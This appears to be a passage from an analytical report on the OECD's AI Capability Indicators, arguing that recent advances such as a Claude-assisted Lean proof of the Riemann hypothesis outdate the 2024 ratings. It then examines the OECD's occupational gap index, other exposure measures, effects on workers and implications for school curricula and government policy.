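In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

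Settling the Riemann hypothesis would not by itself raise AI above level 2 in Problem solving. Mathematicians state the hypothesis in the standard concepts of their field, and Forbus and Kyllonen assign such problems to level 2 at most. A school exercise about two trains belongs to level 3 because the pupil has to turn a story into an equation. Their choice makes sense for a project about work, where problems are rarely stated in exact terms. But a reader who saw only AI's score of 2 out of 5 would not guess that it could settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics.

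The OECD's reasons for its 2024 ratings are now less accurate than the ratings themselves. It marked language models down in Problem solving because they were brittle and hallucinated, but a proof with an invented step would not pass Lean's check. It rated them at the bottom of level 3 in Language because they could not produce well-formed analytical reasoning. Claude's part in the proof contradicts that too, and is hard to reconcile with the OECD's view that language models cannot go substantially beyond existing human knowledge. New ratings would probably put language models at level 3 in Creativity and might well put them at level 3 in Problem solving, though the social and ethical parts of Problem solving would need separate evidence.

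The proof also casts doubt on the order of the levels, which should run from easy to hard for AI. Lebiere lists scientific research as a level 5 task on the Knowledge scale, and housework and support for elderly people as level 4 tasks. AI has now helped produce first-rate mathematical research, although it had not yet mastered housework.

### The promised updates

The OECD knew that the ratings would date quickly and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. It was to cover newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The OECD announced three other steps for the same year:

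- a monthly survey of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, about capabilities that public benchmarks do not assess;
- expert groups that would study research plans in the field and identify possible breakthroughs;
- a workshop to decide which levels most needed new tests or competitions.

In early 2026 the indicators were still in beta. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which the team posted on a European Commission website, listed keeping them up to date and linking them to jobs as the two priorities for the year. *The OECD AI exposure measure* linked them to jobs in 2026. In June, more than a year and a half after the OECD had finalised the existing ratings, the project's OECD home page still listed no new ratings, expert survey or test workshop, though some of this work may have gone ahead without an announcement.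 The survey would have been especially useful in the meantime, since a monthly poll can register a change long before a committee has revised nine scales.

The OECD opened an online repository when it launched the indicators. Researchers can submit benchmarks to it, and the OECD and its experts decide which ones to use in later ratings.

### Reception

The OECD expected many AI researchers to disagree with its ratings and with how it had spread capabilities across the levels. Published criticism by named researchers still appears sparse, and much of the detailed criticism comes from the OECD itself. *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, is a neutral summary that repeats the OECD's warning against treating the indicators as definitive rankings.

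EU institutions have helped to fund and publicise the work, but this does not mean they base policy on it. Two readers responded to the call for evidence in February 2026, and neither disputed a rating. Syamantak Saha wanted more attention to health care, where laws and training methods date from the last century. Edgar Prieto Sarrat suggested that the OECD also track how years of working with AI affect people's own skills and judgement.

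## What the findings say about jobs and schools

A labour ministry can learn little about employment from AI's ratings alone. It also needs to know what people do at work and how well they do it. The project compared AI with the skills of individual workers in 2017 and 2023, and with the demands of occupations in 2026.

### Workers whose skills AI can match

Interviewers for the Survey of Adult Skills also ask people how often they read, calculate and solve problems with computers at work. In his 2017 report, Elliott combined these answers and the test scores with the experts' ratings of AI. He found that 62% of workers used these skills every day at a level computers were close to matching. Another 13% used them daily at a higher level, so about five in six daily users had no clear advantage over computers. The remaining 25% did not use them daily. A clerk who reads invoices every day and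 scores at Level 2 would belong to the 62%, and a roofer who seldom reads on the job would belong to the 25%.

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2023 and treated each skill separately. In literacy, 59% of workers used the skill daily and scored at or below AI's level. In numeracy, on which the experts had been sharply divided, the share was between 27% and 44%. The 59% does not show that workers had gained ground since 2017, because the earlier figure covered all the PIAAC skills together.

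These shares compare AI with workers' skills, not with the work they do, so they don't measure how many jobs are at risk. Workers may have more skill than their jobs require. For example, an adult at Level 4 who spends the day copying addresses isn't counted as matched by AI, although AI could take over the copying. Most of a nurse's job involves skills other than reading, but a nurse at Level 2 who reads charts every morning is still counted as matched.

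### Elliott's doubt about schooling

Elliott doubted that more schooling could keep most workers ahead of machines, and AI's progress since the pilot strengthens his case. If AI reads about as well as an adult at Level 3, a worker needs to reach Level 4 to stay ahead, and no country has raised most of its adults to that level. Even if schools could do so, most workers would be ahead only if AI had not improved in the meantime.

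As Elliott cautions, the test leaves out some skills. A worker who reads no better than AI may still find work that depends on movement or on dealing with people, so the argument holds for reading and arithmetic but does not establish that most workers will have no work left to do.

Elliott also pointed out that employers take a long time to adopt new technology. Slow adoption only delays AI's effects on jobs, though the delay seems to be long. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, report on a representative survey of American workers. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. The OECD's surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, described in *The employment impact of AI* (December 2026), do not point to widespread job losses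 from AI so far. Few firms say AI played a major role in cutting staff. The risk of job loss appears larger for people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and employees of large firms.

Many economists would object to Elliott on other grounds. Bick and colleagues note that when a technology takes over some tasks, the tasks that complement it tend to become more valuable. Jeffrey Roach, chief economist of the American brokerage LPL Financial, goes further in InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential upside* (2026). He cites the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century idea that people use more of a resource in total once technology makes its use more efficient. His example is diagnostic imaging, where cheaper scans brought in more patients and imaging centres are hiring, although many people expected them to cut staff as AI took over the analysis.

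Roach's example is evidence against the fear that work will disappear, but it is less useful for answering Elliott's question of whether displaced workers could do the work that remains. Roach expects the rewards to go to people who can use AI well and apply judgement where it falls short, and he concedes that demand for bookkeeping has fallen. If the new tasks require more judgement than most adults have, many adults could be unable to do them even as demand grows. The outcome depends on what those tasks require, which we cannot learn from a reading test.

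### From skills to occupations

The exposure measure starts from those requirements. The project presented a first version of its database at a conference session in April 2026 and published *The OECD AI exposure measure* on 26 May.

The OECD had described the approach a year earlier in *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*. Job experts judge which level on each of the nine scales an occupation or task requires, starting with a representative sample. AI-based techniques and statistical inference then extend their judgements to the other occupations and tasks in O*NET. The OECD compares the required levels with AI's ratings to produce an index. The 2026 version is the AI Capability Gap index, in which a smaller gap means higher exposure. The Technical Report called an earlier version an "AI Catch-Up Index".

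The simplest index of this kind adds up AI's shortfalls:

G = Σ max(0, rᵢ − aᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the level that the occupation requires on scale i and aᵢ is AI's level. A surplus on one scale does not make up for a shortfall on another. The actual index may weight the scales differently, but its published values look like totals, because some groups of occupations have gaps of about 6 and a single scale can contribute at most 3, the distance from level 2 to level 5.

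A teaching task from O*NET, adapting methods and materials to pupils' different needs and interests, shows how the gap is calculated. The OECD tentatively assigned the task level 5 in Language and Social interaction and level 4 in Problem solving. A teacher has to explain things clearly to pupils from different backgrounds, respond to their emotions and work out what is holding one of them back. AI was rated 3, 2 and 2 on the three scales, so the shortfalls are 2, 3 and 2, which add up to a gap of 7 without counting the other six scales.

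The press figure for education occupations as a whole is lower, at 5.8. A group this broad would normally include less demanding jobs, such as teaching assistant, and a teacher's hardest task may require more than the average school day does. The OECD had also said its first judgements needed validation.

### Which occupations are most exposed

InvestmentNews reported these average gaps:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
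|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists the four most exposed groups in the same order. Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Chief executives, psychiatrists, judges and firefighters have some of the largest gaps.

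The nine ratings may describe several systems that nobody has combined, so a company may not be able to buy a single machine to replace a billing clerk even if the gap is zero.

The high exposure of kitchen and restaurant work is harder to accept. Unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task on the Manipulation scale, and the OECD rated AI at level 2. If a kitchen helper's job demanded nothing else that AI lacks, the total gap would be only 2, even though no robot could do a central part of the job. A lawyer whose work exceeds AI's level by one step on each of six scales would have a gap of 6, even though AI might draft most of the documents. Adding the gaps together makes many small shortfalls count for more than one large one, but a single large shortfall can be enough to keep a machine from doing a job.

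The nine separate gaps are therefore more useful than the total. *The OECD AI exposure measure* stresses that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. A ministry planning courses for data entry keyers and warehouse workers would need to know which kind of system each job is most exposed to.

### A different way to measure exposure

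In the best-known alternative, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) estimated the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help with. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls these exposure scores a central input to the debate about the future of work and argues that they have widened the gap between research and policy.

The two measures can rank the same job very differently. Much of a lawyer's work is reading and writing, so a language model can help with many of the tasks, but it may still lack the judgement that the whole job requires. In *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), the International Labour Organization observes that recent measures based on AI capabilities give high scores to analytical and managerial work as well as to administration. The OECD's index gives a similar result for administration but places chief executives and lawyers at the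 other end. Both results could be right. If AI can assist with many of an occupation's tasks but the capability gap is large, AI will probably change the occupation without replacing the people in it.

Both measures share a weakness of O*NET, which describes the American version of each occupation. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) introduces an index for Britain, partly because most existing indexes assume that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, when jobs with the same title vary a great deal. An accounts clerk in a small firm may also answer the telephone and calm angry customers. Jobs also differ between countries, which further complicates measurement for the OECD, whose members range from Mexico to Japan.

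Researchers can also study what people use AI for rather than what it could do. Anthropic's Economic Index does this by matching millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. The OECD objects that chats do not cover the full range of abilities that occupations require. Bick and colleagues add that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities found in many occupations. In their survey, exposure scores only partly account for why workers use AI more in some occupations and tasks than in others.

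### What old ratings do to the index

The gap also depends on how recent AI's ratings are. When the exposure measure came out, the OECD's newest published ratings were from November 2024, so the index almost certainly describes AI as it was 18 months earlier. Any progress since then makes the true gaps smaller than the published ones.

The error is probably largest for professional work on a computer. According to InvestmentNews, the OECD also calculated that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences.

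Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that part of this has already happened. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. The best agent's success rate had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while an index built on the 2024 ratings would not have changed.

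The test covers only projects that a person can do remotely, so it has no bearing on the gaps for cooks or firefighters. Freelancers also have to find clients and agree with them on the work, and the best agent still fell short on more than half of the projects. However, for work defined by a clear brief and delivered as a file, the one-level scenario is now a better guide than the OECD's main results.

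### Exposure and displacement

The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what societies choose. Digital Watch reported this caveat prominently. InvestmentNews opened by saying that the OECD had found the workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk", and that for much of the clerical workforce the risk had already arrived. Its article gives the caveat several paragraphs later, so a reader who stopped at the opening would have mistaken a comparison of abilities for a prediction about employment.

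Whether exposure to AI harms workers depends partly on whether they could find other work. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) combined exposure with an index of workers' capacity to adapt, based on characteristics that help people change jobs. They covered 356 occupations that employ nearly all American workers. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, were in occupations with high exposure and low capacity, mostly clerical and administrative.

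Those are also the occupations with the smallest gaps in the OECD's index. The alarm in the press about clerks was therefore premature as an account of what had happened, but it was reasonable to think that clerks had the most to fear. The finding also means that Elliott's worry applies to fewer people, because most of the highly exposed workers seem fairly well placed to change jobs if they have to.

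### Teachers and their work

For education ministries, the OECD separates the question of how AI might change teaching from the question of what pupils should learn if AI can do much of the work school prepares them for.

The OECD suggests that if AI could reliably give lessons and feedback, teachers might spend more time mentoring and motivating pupils and handling difficult relationships. The high levels it assigned to adapting lessons imply that AI could not yet take over that task. A gap measured across a whole occupation does not show this division of labour, so the OECD plans to examine tasks one at a time with teachers and others who know the work. They would discuss whether society wants AI to do a task, whether a suitable system exists or is on the way, and how people would have to adjust.

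The results would be vignettes, short stories about work in which AI has reached a certain level. The OECD's first example is about an epidemic and places AI at the midpoint of the Problem solving scale. AI systems detect the outbreak, run experiments in robotic laboratories and help design a vaccine, while people direct the response, handle the ethical questions and do much of the physical work. The story makes a midpoint rating easier to imagine, but it seems to credit AI with too much, since noticing a problem that nobody has stated belongs to level 4 on that scale.

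### What pupils should learn

The OECD's curriculum framework sorts learning goals into those to keep, those to remove or revise, and those to add. In *What should teachers teach and students learn in a future of powerful AI?*, the OECD also asks whether some competencies will become obsolete, whether schools need new ones, and how the order of the content and the ways of learning it would change.

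Marc Fuster Rabella's working paper *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (2025), which the project lists among its publications, applies this kind of thinking to writing. He draws on curriculum theory and the history of how technology has changed ideas about what is worth teaching. He chose writing because AI's writing ability is already highly visible and schools can already see some of the consequences. He then considers scenarios in which AI masters much wider sets of human abilities.

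AI's ability to do a task weakens one argument for teaching it but not the others. GPT-4 outscored the average 15-year-old in reading in 2023, and that was no reason to stop teaching children to read. Writing is a good example because schools teach it for several reasons. A ministry might drop practice in standard business letters, which AI writes well, if it cared only about the finished text. It would have reason to keep the argumentative essay, however good AI's essays are, if pupils learn to reason by writing one. It might also add practice in finding errors in an AI's draft. But a pupil who has never written a simple letter may not be able to write the essay or judge the draft, so the order in which schools teach these skills matters.

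The OECD suggests that creativity and ethical judgement may become more important as other goals lose relevance. Elliott's argument about literacy applies here too. A country needs to know how many pupils could become more creative than AI before it reorganises its schools around creativity. PIAAC could help answer this question for reading because it showed how scores were distributed across the whole adult population. The AI Capability Indicators are not based on such a distribution, so a ministry can use them to see where AI is weak, but not whether most people could learn to do better.

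### Use by governments

The most visible official interest has come from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the European Union. In *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, the French politician Marietta Karamanli (2026) describes the indicators to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly as a system governments can use to monitor AI's abilities. She wrote the report for the Assembly's political affairs committee, which adopted a draft resolution on 8 September 2026.

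In its draft, the committee welcomes the OECD's indicators and other AI tools in general terms but bases no recommendation on the gap index. It cites an OECD estimate that the occupations at highest risk of automation account for 27% of employment, and notes that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also repeats the OECD's view that sectors with much manual work, such as construction and care for the elderly, may be less exposed, although production and kitchen work rank near the top of the gap index.

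Governments can also use other classifications, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which appeared in August, three months after the OECD's measure.

In the draft resolution, Karamanli's committee asks the OECD for a scorecard that compares countries on how many organisations have adopted AI and how many involved their workers in the decision. The scorecard would also cover the effects on wages, hours and health, and who receives training. The committee wants regional figures as well, so that governments can see which places are falling behind.
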